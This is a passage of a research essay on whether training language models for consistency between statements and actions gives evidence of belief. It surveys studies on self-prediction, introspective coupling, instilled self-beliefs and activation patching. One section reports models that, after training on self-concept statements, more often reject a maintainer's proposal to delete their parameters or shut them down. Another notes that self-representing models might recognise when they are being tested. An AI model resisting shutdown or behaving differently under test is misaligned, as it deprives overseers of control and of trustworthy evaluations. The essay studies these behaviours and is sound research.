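Some invented numbers can show how much the choice of test matters. Suppose we start out 20% confident that a model has a belief-like state about some subject. Without consistency training, its words and actions would agree with probability 0.9 if it has the state and 0.3 if it doesn't. If they do agree, our confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{0.42} \approx 43\%.$$

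Now suppose researchers have trained the model to agree on this subject. Agreement there has probability 0.98 if the model has the state and 0.95 if it doesn't, because the training would probably have produced it either way. The same calculation gives about 20.5%, so the agreement is almost no evidence for the state. The researchers then test a held-out domain, where we assume agreement has probability 0.8 if the model has the state and 0.2 if it doesn't.

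| Illustrative evidence | Probability with the state | Probability without it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement without training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Agreement in the trained domain | 0.98 | 0.95 | 20.5% |
| The same, then success in a held-out domain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 51% |
| The same, then failure in a held-out domain | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% |

So nearly all the evidence about whether the model has beliefs comes from the held-out test. Passing it makes us more confident that the model has beliefs than the untrained agreement did, while failing it makes us much less confident than we were at the start.

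The 0.2 probability of success without the state is an average over two possibilities, separate responses and a policy of consistency, which have very different chances of passing the test. Suppose we are initially 60% confident in separate responses, which would produce agreement in the held-out domain with probability 0.1, and 20% confident in a policy, which would produce it with probability 0.5. The average, weighted by our confidence in each, is still 0.2. After a success, our confidence in separate responses falls to about 18%, but our confidence in a policy rises to about 31%. We would still need another kind of test to tell the policy from a belief-like state.

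How well a held-out test can rule out a policy depends on the answers it requires. A model that had learned to name extreme harms for every category of request might have matched Llama's higher consistency scores on the held-out categories. The results on the held-out coins are harder to explain by a policy like this, because each coin required a different number.

### The prior has to describe the trained model

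The example used the same 20% prior before and after training, which assumes that training didn't change the chance of a belief-like state. But training could create such a state or weaken one that was already there. The prior has to be our confidence that the trained model has the state, before we see its test results.

A position paper by Pres and colleagues gives a reason to think that broad consistency training could raise this prior. A model can satisfy a few narrow requirements with unconnected behaviours and descriptions. As the requirements cover more contexts, it becomes more efficient for the model to represent its tendencies once and use that representation everywhere. Pres and colleagues say that consistent behaviour doesn't strictly require such a representation, and they discuss it as a possible safety concern, since a model that represents itself might also recognise when someone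 is testing it. They don't offer evidence that current training has this effect. Slocum and colleagues did find, though, that the variety of their documents was a key reason why the implanted claims carried over to other contexts more than they did after fine-tuning on paraphrases.

If training raised the prior to 40%, agreement in the trained domain would leave us about 41% confident, and success on a held-out test would bring us to 73%. If it lowered the prior to 10%, the same results would give 10% and 31%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show that two people could accept the same test results and still disagree because they viewed the training differently.

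Africa and Mani prove a result that helps in judging which way the prior should move. They consider procedures that sample several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. This selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring outputs have it more often, and rarer if they have it less often. Drawing more samples strengthens the effect.

By analogy, rewarding consistency should favour a belief-like state only if outputs that depend on the state tend to score higher than outputs that don't. In a narrow domain, memorised answers score almost as well, so the reward gives the state little advantage. The advantage would be larger if the training covered so many situations that memorised answers often failed. The analogy is loose because the proof is about choosing among finished outputs, while reinforcement learning also changes how the model produces them.

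### Why the direction of training matters

In one example from Self-CTRL, a user asks Llama to read applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" and to highlight candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original Llama offered to help, although its rule prohibited promoting discrimination. After explanation training, it still asked for the statements, but its rule now prohibited giving instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. After behaviour training, it kept a rule against discrimination and refused. All eight jurors judged the rule and the response consistent in both cases, so the score doesn't show whether training changed the rule or the response.

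Explanation training leaves the behaviour roughly fixed, so there is already a fact for the model to report. If its reports also become accurate in cases that nobody scored, this is some evidence that it uses information about its own dispositions to describe them. The belief would then be about the model itself, for example that it helps with requests like this one. Accurate reports wouldn't show that the behaviour itself comes from a belief. For example, a person can correctly report that they bite their nails when nervous, even though the nail-biting doesn't express a belief.

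*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that explanation training can do this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint towards one option in a multiple-choice question. They based the target explanations on the model's behaviour before training and never updated them. But the training also changed the model's behaviour somewhat, so in some cases the explanations were no longer accurate. A model that had only memorised them would keep describing its earlier behaviour in these cases.

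When the researchers added a penalty that kept the behaviour close to the original, the model's explanations mostly followed its new behaviour, doing so in 79% of these cases for the hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. Both versions of the training used the same explanations as targets, so what the model learned from them depended on another part of the training. Guo and colleagues suspect that the link between explanations and behaviour forms when the targets stay close to the model's current behaviour, though one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, counted against this. They don't claim that the model is aware of its own thinking. Each question about a change included the original prompt, so the model could have reached its explanation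 partly by working through the task again.

Behaviour training, by contrast, may create the disposition that the model reports. Agreement between the report and the behaviour may then be evidence of something like an intention, if the stated rule guides the behaviour. Researchers could test this by changing the rule and checking whether the behaviour changes too. The control that hid Llama's rule from the judge gives some reason to doubt that the behaviour would change.

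Behaviour training could still lead to a belief about the new behaviour. A good test would be to ask the model about a side effect that the stated rules don't mention, such as Llama's more frequent refusals of harmless requests. If Llama described itself as overcautious without being trained to, that would be better evidence of a belief about its own conduct than its agreement with the old rule.

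The position paper suggests that each direction should help the other, because better-aligned models are easier to explain and models that explain themselves well are easier to control. Self-CTRL gives little support to the first claim, since Llama's rules still didn't help an outsider predict what it would do after behaviour training.

### Objections from the other two views

People who think trained consistency is weak evidence can object that a held-out domain is rarely new to the model. Researchers keep it out of the consistency training, but pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning may have covered it thoroughly. Developers may also start training on any test that becomes well known, and success on it would then be as weak evidence of belief as agreement in the trained domain.

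This objection is a good reason to be careful with the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. If earlier training made success likely with or without the state, the two numbers would be closer together and the test would count for less. But the objection is weaker where training rewarded a different answer from the one the model gave. Guo and colleagues trained their model to describe its old behaviour, and where its old and new behaviour differed, it mostly described the new. Herrmann and Levinstein also warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we track the truth about many things. Similarly, a model rewarded for agreement could come to agree in more than one way.

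Those who compare models with people can object that this is a double standard. We don't check whether a single internal state lies behind both a child's promise and the child's later conduct, and for all we know many human beliefs are loose collections of habits. But we do become stricter with people when we suspect coaching. A lawyer who thinks a witness has rehearsed asks about details the rehearsal is unlikely to have covered, without doubting that the witness has beliefs. We know that a model has been coached, and we are also less sure that it has beliefs at all.

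The comparison with people does count against requiring a single internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model which tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though it would lack a single belief-like representation. A dispositionalist can go further and count a collection of habits as a belief if it produced the right words and actions in new domains, and kept doing so as the evidence and goals changed. Altering the model's activations would matter to a dispositionalist only for predicting what the model will do, whereas a representationalist would need such tests to find out whether one state produced both the statement and the action.

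## Whether trained consistency carries over to untrained domains

After training a model to be consistent, researchers can test whether it is also consistent in a held-out domain, meaning a subject, format or kind of action that they used only for testing. Consistency there is evidence of belief to the extent that a model without the belief would have failed the test.

A model can pass some tests just by giving the answer that is usually right. Suppose researchers ask a model whether small changes to a question would change its answer, and only 5% of the changes do. A model that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time, whatever the questions were. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) subtract the score that a rule like this would get from the model's score. They call the remainder self-modeling skill, which is zero for a model that always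 answers "no".

A model can also pass a test in an untrained domain through a single habit, as might have happened on Self-CTRL's held-out categories of request. So it matters how specific the required answer is, as well as how unfamiliar the domain is.

### How far a test is from the training

If researchers have trained a model to describe accurately how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, they could test it on tasks less and less similar to that training.

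| What is new | Example | How a model could pass without the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Another request for a discriminatory argument | It has learned a response to requests worded like this |
| The category | A request about weapons | It describes itself as refusing only extreme requests, whatever the category |
| The format | Picking which of three requests it would refuse, instead of stating a rule | The same policy, if that is enough to pick out an answer |
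| The kind of action | Using recruitment software to screen out minority applicants, or declining to | General caution, or a link between words and actions learned from human text |

Consistency on new items and categories mainly rules out memorised answers, since a broad policy could produce it as easily as a belief could. Consistency that carries over from answering questions to using tools is harder to explain as a policy, because a habit of writing certain sentences doesn't determine how the model will use a tool. But a model that is cautious in everything would also pass that test. The best tests call for an action that the belief predicts and general caution doesn't, much as animal researchers look for a second task in which the trained habit wouldn't help.

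### Six beliefs about the self

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took their predictions from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's model of human psychology, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, people hold core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable. These beliefs shape their immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. If training a language model on immediate thoughts gives it such a belief, the other three should change as well.

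The researchers used ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained six versions of each model, every one on about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and questions ("What went through your mind?") were the same for all six, but each version's replies were written as if by someone with a different belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

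Wu and colleagues trained the models' statements and then looked for changes in behaviour that they had not trained. They did not reward the models for matching their actions to their words. This weakens the argument that training would have produced any agreement whether or not the models had beliefs, which is a stronger objection to Self-CTRL.

To measure the changes, clinicians wrote a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the answers matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief. The researchers didn't have the models generate text, but counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as a model's choice. They used the average to avoid penalizing long replies.

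The questionnaire covers eight levels of Beck's model. Training used one of them, immediate thoughts. The researchers excluded two others, emotions and reactions to contrary evidence, because the training replies overlapped with them. At each of the remaining five levels, every model chose the trained belief more often than it had before training.

| Untrained level | What the question asks for | Rise across the ten models, in percentage points |
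|---|---|---|
| Core belief statements | A general description of oneself | 19.4 to 31.9 |
| Intermediate beliefs | A conditional rule for living | 19.4 to 30.6 |
| Coping | What one does | 8.3 to 22.2 |
| Attention and memory | What one notices or remembers | 8.3 to 20.8 |
| Attribution | Why the event happened | 9.7 to 23.6 |

Averaged over the levels and beliefs, the rise was 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, from the 17% expected by chance (one in six) to between 31% and 41%. This was about as large as the rise for immediate thoughts. Wu and colleagues also measured how training had changed a model's activations on the questions about immediate thoughts, and added that change to the untrained model's activations. This reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift at the other levels.

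### What else could explain the shift

To test whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, Wu and colleagues trained versions of three models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. These versions chose "worthy" replies more often than before, by 14 to 24 points, but the increase was 5 to 17 points larger in the versions trained on feeling worthy. For all six beliefs, the version trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral version did.

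Copied wording explains little of the shift in questionnaire results. None of the questionnaire's 576 replies appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the third of items whose replies most resembled the training text shifted by 39 points, but the third whose replies resembled it least still shifted by 15 points.

The general tone of the trained belief, negative or positive, explains more of the change in a model's replies than the particular belief does. A model trained on a negative belief had three negative replies to choose from, so picking among them at random would match the trained belief 33% of the time. Across negative and positive beliefs, the actual rate was between 46% and 52%, so about half of the replies with the trained tone expressed a belief that the model had not been trained on. In a statistical model of the changes, tone accounted for 30% of the variation, and adding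 the particular belief raised this to 40%. The belief of being unlovable was an exception, because training on it raised "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. The clinicians had also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

Versions of the questionnaire about two other people, called Sam and Jordan, gave results that count more heavily against the reading that the models acquired beliefs about themselves. Judgements about Sam, Jordan and the model itself changed by similar amounts, within 2.4 points of each other, although Jordan never appeared in the training. Someone who concludes that they are incapable doesn't usually conclude that everyone else is too.

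Wu and colleagues also examined how much the situation mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted the score that each reply received after the bare instruction "Say something." The shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the original shift apparently came from the model becoming more likely to produce certain kinds of sentence in any context, which looks more like a broad policy than a belief applied to the situation.

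### Answering "I don't know"

The behavioural tests are stronger evidence because their results are harder to explain as a preference for certain sentences. Wu and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option, and predicted that the belief of being incapable would matter most on this test. In four sets of trained Llama and Qwen models, the incapable version gave "I don't know" a probability 6.8 to 15.8 points higher than its capable counterpart did, while the other pairs of beliefs differed by at most 3.2 points. In a fifth set, from a Gemma model, the difference was 11.9 points, but the other pairs also differed by 6 to 7 points.

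Without "I don't know" as an option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the incapable versions did not know less. When the option was added, the incapable version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it on questions that both had answered correctly. It had not simply picked up the phrase from training, where the phrase occurred in only 4 of its 343 replies. The phrase occurred in 5 of the replies written from the belief of being worthless, yet that belief had a smaller effect on this test. The incapable versions were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

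Few of the 17 behavioural measures gave results as clear. The only other prediction to hold in all five sets was that models trained on the belief that they were worthless would be less likely to state a need of their own. The belief that they were unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour. Confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems changed with the general tone of the training, regardless of which belief produced that tone. Conformity did not change. In a negotiation task, the models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

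The models had been trained in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they answered the questionnaire as a helpful assistant, or without a role, the shift was still 44% to 88% as large, so it was not confined to that role. But describing the belief in the prompt, without any training, also produced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effects come from the belief and not from fine-tuning itself. The same result would follow if both methods led the model to play a character who feels incapable. Controlling for similarity of wording removed the belief-specific part of the questionnaire shift for prompted models, but not for trained ones.

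The behavioural tests, like the questionnaire, compared the probabilities of replies that the researchers had written. They show that training on reactions to a late bus can change what a model is likely to say about a factual question. These subjects are far apart, but the behaviour tested is still a choice of text.

### Statements about what the model is

A second experiment of this kind trained models on statements even less connected to action. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to say that "I" refers to the model's parameters, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers, which also covered what would count as its end. A separate model checked that none of this material expressed a preference, intention, action or value judgement.

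Hao and Ho then told each version that a maintainer proposed to end one of these things and leave the rest alone. A version that had learned "I am my parameters" became 45 percentage points more likely to reject the deletion of its parameters. The corresponding increases were 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. When the proposal was to end something a version did not identify with, rejection became less likely in 14 of the 20 cases, whereas a general urge towards self-protection would have made it more likely in all of them.

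The trained statements also led the models to choose differently in different circumstances. Hao and Ho presented the models with a plan to shut down the deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a replacement. The versions trained to identify with their parameters approved 74% of the time if the replacement had identical parameters, but only 18% of the time if it was unrelated. The untrained models approved slightly more often when the replacement was unrelated. A simple habit of refusing to be deleted could not produce this pattern, though the models might have worked out their answers from the definitions. These models, too, were choosing among written options in an imagined situation.

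### Training models to predict themselves

Zeng and colleagues trained models directly on questions about their own behaviour, so their work is closer to explanation training. A typical question shows a prompt and an edited version, and asks whether the edit would change the model's answer. Strong models do surprisingly badly on these questions. In one example, a short misleading remark in a simple maths problem changed GPT-5.5's usual answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, although both models had predicted no change.

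The researchers used reinforcement learning on questions drawn from about 100 datasets. They then tested the models on four other datasets, covering maths, coding, safety and social bias, using nine types of question. The models had to answer some types with a yes or no and others with a probability, and for one type they had to write an edit that would change their own answer. A skill score of 1 is the maximum, and 0 is no better than guessing from overall frequencies.

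| Model | Skill before training | Skill after training on all question types | Share of the improvement due to better predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |

The last column is there because a model scores nothing if its answer is in the wrong format. Zeng and colleagues write the raw score, before any subtraction for guessing, as $s = pq$, where $p$ is the share of answers that a program can read and $q$ is the average quality of those answers. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, they credit better prediction with

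$$\phi_{\text{self}} = \frac{p_0 + p_1}{2}\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

and better formatting with the rest. For Llama and gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the improvement came from formatting. Qwen's improvement was mostly genuine but very small.

Some of the training carried over to new formats. When Zeng and colleagues trained Llama or gpt-oss-20b on a single question type, the model's average skill across all nine types rose, whichever type they used. For Qwen, several of the types lowered the average when used alone. They also trained the models on long conversations in which the model had worked as an agent, asking it to predict how a judge would rate its conduct if someone had changed an earlier message. This training alone improved Llama and gpt-oss-20b on the ordinary questions but made Qwen worse. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, did not carry over reliably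 from one question type to another, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this.

Zeng and colleagues doubt that the improvement comes from privileged access, meaning information about a model that only the model itself can use. If it did, each trained model should predict itself better than another model could. But a trained Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did, although this comparison is hard to interpret because Llama began with much less skill. Qwen and gpt-oss-20b each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen's skill was 0.129 and gpt-oss-20b's was 0.067. On gpt-oss-20b's behaviour, gpt-oss-20b's skill was 0.125 and Qwen's was 0.085. The researchers conclude that a model's general ability probably matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

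People can have beliefs about themselves without privileged access to their own minds. For example, a person can know that an optical illusion will fool them because it fools nearly everyone. But if a model predicts its own behavior only by knowing how language models tend to respond, its correct predictions are little evidence that its statements and actions have a common source within it.

### When training changes the behaviour it describes

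Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much the same before any special training. They showed 12 models the exact test questions and asked them how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The models' predictions for different situations correlated with their behaviour at 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Asking about the model itself mostly made the answers more flattering.

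They then trained four models, each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions. Each model had to estimate how often it would answer "yes" to questions of a given kind, and the researchers used these estimates to measure how well it predicted its own bias towards saying "yes". All four improved on kinds of question left out of the training. But the training also changed how the models answered, so the records were partly out of date by the time the models had learned them.

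After the training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions of its own behaviour correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Someone who checked the predictions only against records of the old behaviour would have overestimated how well they matched the new. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, also partly described its old behaviour, but the correlations in their table suggest the opposite, at 0.93 for the new behaviour and 0.74 for the old. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well.

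The amount of change probably depends on the training. Zeng and colleagues also used records made beforehand, and found no significant difference when they updated the records as they went along. Guo and colleagues found that explanations could follow a model's new behaviour if a penalty kept that behaviour close to the old. In all of these set-ups, researchers have to measure the behaviour again after training to tell whether the model's words and actions agree.

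Training can also make a model easier to predict without improving its self-knowledge. The correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after the training on a test of discrimination in decisions about people. But a prediction based only on the average of other models also improved, by 0.13, because Llama's behaviour had become more like theirs. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found a positive remainder in all four models on this test, but no consistent gain on tests of factual ability or of giving in to pressure.

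Training on single answers also failed to carry over to general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its stated tendencies and its behaviour hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that the model computes something about its next response while reading the prompt, so training can teach it to report this. They suggest that it may not represent how often it does something across many situations while it answers, in which case training could only teach it the figure.

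Blandfort and Pawar's results are more discouraging than those of Zeng and colleagues. This may be partly because Blandfort and Pawar used supervised fine-tuning, which also transferred poorly in the Zeng study. Most of the questions in the Zeng study also concerned single prompts, so its models did not have to move from single answers to general tendencies.

### Whether any domain is untrained

All of these tests face the objection that a domain kept out of fine-tuning was still in pretraining. In novels and on internet forums, people who call themselves useless also tend to give up, and a model that can continue such text has already learned that the two go together. Fine-tuning it on self-critical reactions may only make it write like that sort of person, and the "I don't know" would then follow from pretraining. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that models may have learned from human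 text how people's beliefs organise what they say and do. The objection also applies to Hao and Ho, since human writing has many characters who resist death.

The possibility that pretraining had already connected words with actions is a good objection to the claim that fine-tuning taught the model this connection, but a weaker objection to the claim that the model has a belief. A dispositionalist needn't care which stage of training produced the pattern. A representationalist still has to ask whether pretraining connected the words and actions through one internal state or through many separate habits, and we can't tell which from transfer alone.

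Researchers can try to get around the objection by inventing a domain. The biases of the coins in Self-CTRL did not appear in any text written before the experiment, and Guo and colleagues tested their method on nonsense questions about which models could have no prior opinions. An invented domain contains no familiar facts, but coins and multiple-choice questions are still familiar in form.

The most common answer to this objection is to use matched controls. The six versions of each model in Wu and colleagues' experiment shared the same pretraining and read about the same events, so the differences between them must come from the replies they were fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning therefore determined which pattern appeared, though the model could still have learned the pattern itself in pretraining. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general is a stricter control for self-knowledge,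 because it measures how well a model could answer using what it has read about AI systems. Before training, the model did as well on this question as when asked about itself.

Researchers could also train a model to make statements that don't match its actions. For example, they could reward Llama for giving a coin's probability of tails whenever they asked for heads. If it then did the same for coins left out of this training, it would have to be using information about how it flips them, and it could hardly have learned the reversal from human text. Its statements would be wrong, but they would depend on the same information as its actions. If it gave the ordinary answer for the new coins instead, it would have learned the reversal only for the coins used in training.

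Wu and colleagues replaced part of the training data for one negative belief with replies based on the other two. They then measured how much further the model shifted towards the intended belief than towards the others. This lead shrank by an average of 6.2 points more than it did with neutral replacements. Some of the extra shrinkage is to be expected, because the replacements also trained the other two beliefs, but Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect spreads only if the reactions come from a single belief. Each reply was still something a person might say, so the experiment did not break any link between words and actions that the model had learned from human text.

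## Whether statements and actions draw on the same internal representation

A model's statements and actions may match because one internal state, a shared representation, helps produce both, or because the model has two separate habits that match. Transfer to an untrained domain doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers can test this more directly by changing something inside the model that affects its actions and checking whether its statements change too.

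### Reading a state and changing it

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers usually build a probe for truth. They feed a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations at one layer for each sentence, and label them true or false. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. If the classifier also does well on new sentences, the layer contains information that separates true sentences from false ones.

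A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their hand, but people don't use their bones to remember their age. The result of a probe also depends on the labels researchers choose. In a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello, labelling the board by black and white gave very different results from labelling it by "my turn" and "your turn".

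Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a representation, by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took multiple-choice questions such as "What is 2 + 2?" and made a second version of each that suggested a wrong answer, for example by adding that a maths expert usually picks it. They ran the plain version and saved its activations. Then they ran the second version, replaced its activations with the saved ones while the model processed the prompt, and let the model answer as usual. Patching raised the rate at which Google's small Gemma 2 2B avoided following the wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Patching only one layer raised it to 65%. The activations that differed between the two versions were therefore part of what made the model follow the suggestion.

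Researchers can look for a shared representation by applying the same patch twice, once while the model acts and once while it describes the action, and comparing the effects. Guo and colleagues did this with the Qwen3-8B models they had trained to explain their own answers.

### Explanations that follow current behaviour

Their training objective had two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

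The first term trains the model to give the stored explanation $e$ of the original model's behaviour when asked the question $q$. The second term penalises changes in behaviour. It grows as the model's probabilities for its ordinary answers, $p(y \mid x)$, move away from the original model's, $p_0(y \mid x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty slowed the change in behaviour but did not stop it. The model's explanations then matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour that the targets described. Guo and colleagues call this, their main finding, introspective coupling. With hints in multiple-choice questions, the coupling appeared once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005, and it also appeared in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

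The penalty may matter because it keeps the model's own answers a useful guide to the explanations that training rewards. With the penalty, about 86% of the model's answers during training on hints still matched the original ones, so a model that worked out its explanations from its own answers would usually match the training target. Without the penalty, only about 54% matched, so this method would often fail and the model would do better to learn the old behaviour separately.

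To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the trained model did when explaining the original's behaviour. The trained model explained its own behaviour correctly about 88% of the time, so it had some advantage over another model with the same starting point.

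In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the target explanations with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's own in only 53% of cases. Even when every target came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched Qwen's current behaviour better than they matched Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Imitation doesn't easily explain this result, because the target explanations described a different model.

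It is less clear how much disagreement between the targets and current behaviour the coupling can survive. When the researchers put random errors into the targets, the coupling disappeared once fewer than about 70% of the targets matched current behaviour. With Llama's explanations, a 53% match was enough. This may be because the random-error test used a higher learning rate, at which wrong targets did more damage.

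For the patching test, the researchers paired prompts that contained the same hint but differed in whether removing it would change the answer. They copied activations from one prompt of a pair into the other, at one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far this moved the output:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}.$$

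Here $\ell$ is the score the model gives an output, the source is the prompt the patch is copied from, and the target is the prompt it is copied into. The effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it makes the output the same as for the source.

They made each patch once while the model answered the question and once while it explained how its answer would change. Patches that had a large effect on the answer usually had a large effect on the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and tokens. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

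### How much of the overlap comes from the design

The question that asks for an explanation begins with the whole original prompt, including the hint. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations over the original prompt don't depend on whether a request for an answer or for an explanation follows. A patch there changes the same activations in both cases. Even a model with unconnected habits for answering and explaining would have to get its information from those tokens, so the experiment's design should produce some correlation.

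The other two models took the same test, and their lower correlations show that the test's design alone doesn't produce a correlation of 0.89. The original model is a poor comparison because, given a few examples and no training, it explained its behaviour correctly only 14–18% of the time, so its explanations contained little that a patch could change consistently. The model trained without the penalty is a better comparison because it had learned to give explanations, though mostly of its old behaviour. Its correlation was 0.527, and the difference between that and 0.89 is therefore the best evidence for shared processing.

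Even a perfect correlation would show only that the answer and the explanation depend on activations at the same layers and tokens. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and the answer could depend on some of them and the explanation on others. A stricter test would be to find the part of the activation that controls the answer, without using any explanations, and then check whether changing only that part also changes the explanation.

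Guo and colleagues also ran a version of the patching test without shared tokens. They compared the explanation with the answer the model gave when the hint was absent, which is what the explanation is supposed to predict. When they took activations from a prompt where the answer would change and copied them into one where it would not, both outputs moved together. Copying in the other direction did not have this effect. The largest effects were about half the size of those in the main test. The model trained without the penalty showed no significant correlation in either direction, so the training had probably created some link between the two outputs. But if a single state were behind both outputs, copying should presumably work in both directions, and the researchers have no explanation for the asymmetry.

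Their test with invented questions gives a different kind of evidence. One question was which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The researchers trained Qwen to answer one set of these questions, but trained it to give explanations only for ordinary questions. Its explanations were right 90.5% of the time for the invented set and 79.8% of the time for a second invented set, for which it had learned neither answers nor explanations. A model with only the explanation training predicted this model's behaviour at chance.

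The second figure needs a caveat. The new questions had no right answers, and the model deferred to whatever the hint suggested. Removing the hint would therefore change its answer unless the hint matched the option it would have picked anyway, so its task was in effect to report that option. This was still not trivial, because the original model tended to repeat the hinted answer instead. The model's picks without the hint were also spread almost evenly over the four options, so a general rule about how language models respond wouldn't have predicted them.

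The model may have found the option by answering the question again without the hint and reporting the result. Its statement and its action would then draw on a common source, but that source would be whatever the model has learned about the subject of the question, not a stored belief about its own conduct. Similarly, people asked whether they would recommend a restaurant think about the restaurant, not about themselves.

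This matters for Self-CTRL because Pres and colleagues asked Llama for its rule about discriminatory requests without giving it a particular request to work through. To state the rule correctly, Llama would have needed information about how it handles such requests in general. Guo and colleagues' kind of training might not provide that information, and the models that Blandfort and Pawar trained to predict single responses got no better at describing their general tendencies.

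### Information that does not settle the action

A model can also have the right information, and even report it correctly, without acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small text grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The experiment involved no consistency training.

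The researchers estimated what the model believed about its situation with probes for its location, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. These gave a probability for each possible state of the game. They estimated what the model valued from its choices, by a method called inverse reinforcement learning: they looked for the values under which the moves it made would be most likely. If $\hat q(s)$ is the probability that the probes assign to state $s$, and $g(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the position that move $a$ leads to from there, then the belief-action gap for the chosen move is

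$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

The gap is zero if the model makes the move that its estimated beliefs and values favour. Suppose the probes indicate that the model is probably just left of the key, and its past choices indicate that it wants the key. Moving right would then give a gap near zero, and moving up would give a larger one.

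Okcu and colleagues measured the gap over 3,194 decisions, first when the model was forced to move without reasoning and then after it had reasoned.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded state (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Exact location decoded correctly, in states new to the probes | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Decoded location at most one step off, in states new to the probes | 95.5% | 60.8% |

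Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to those its estimated beliefs and values favoured, even though the probes' estimates of the state became less certain. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, when the researchers counted only the steps where every probe was correct both times. They conclude that the improvement in consistency did not come simply from a better internal representation of the grid.

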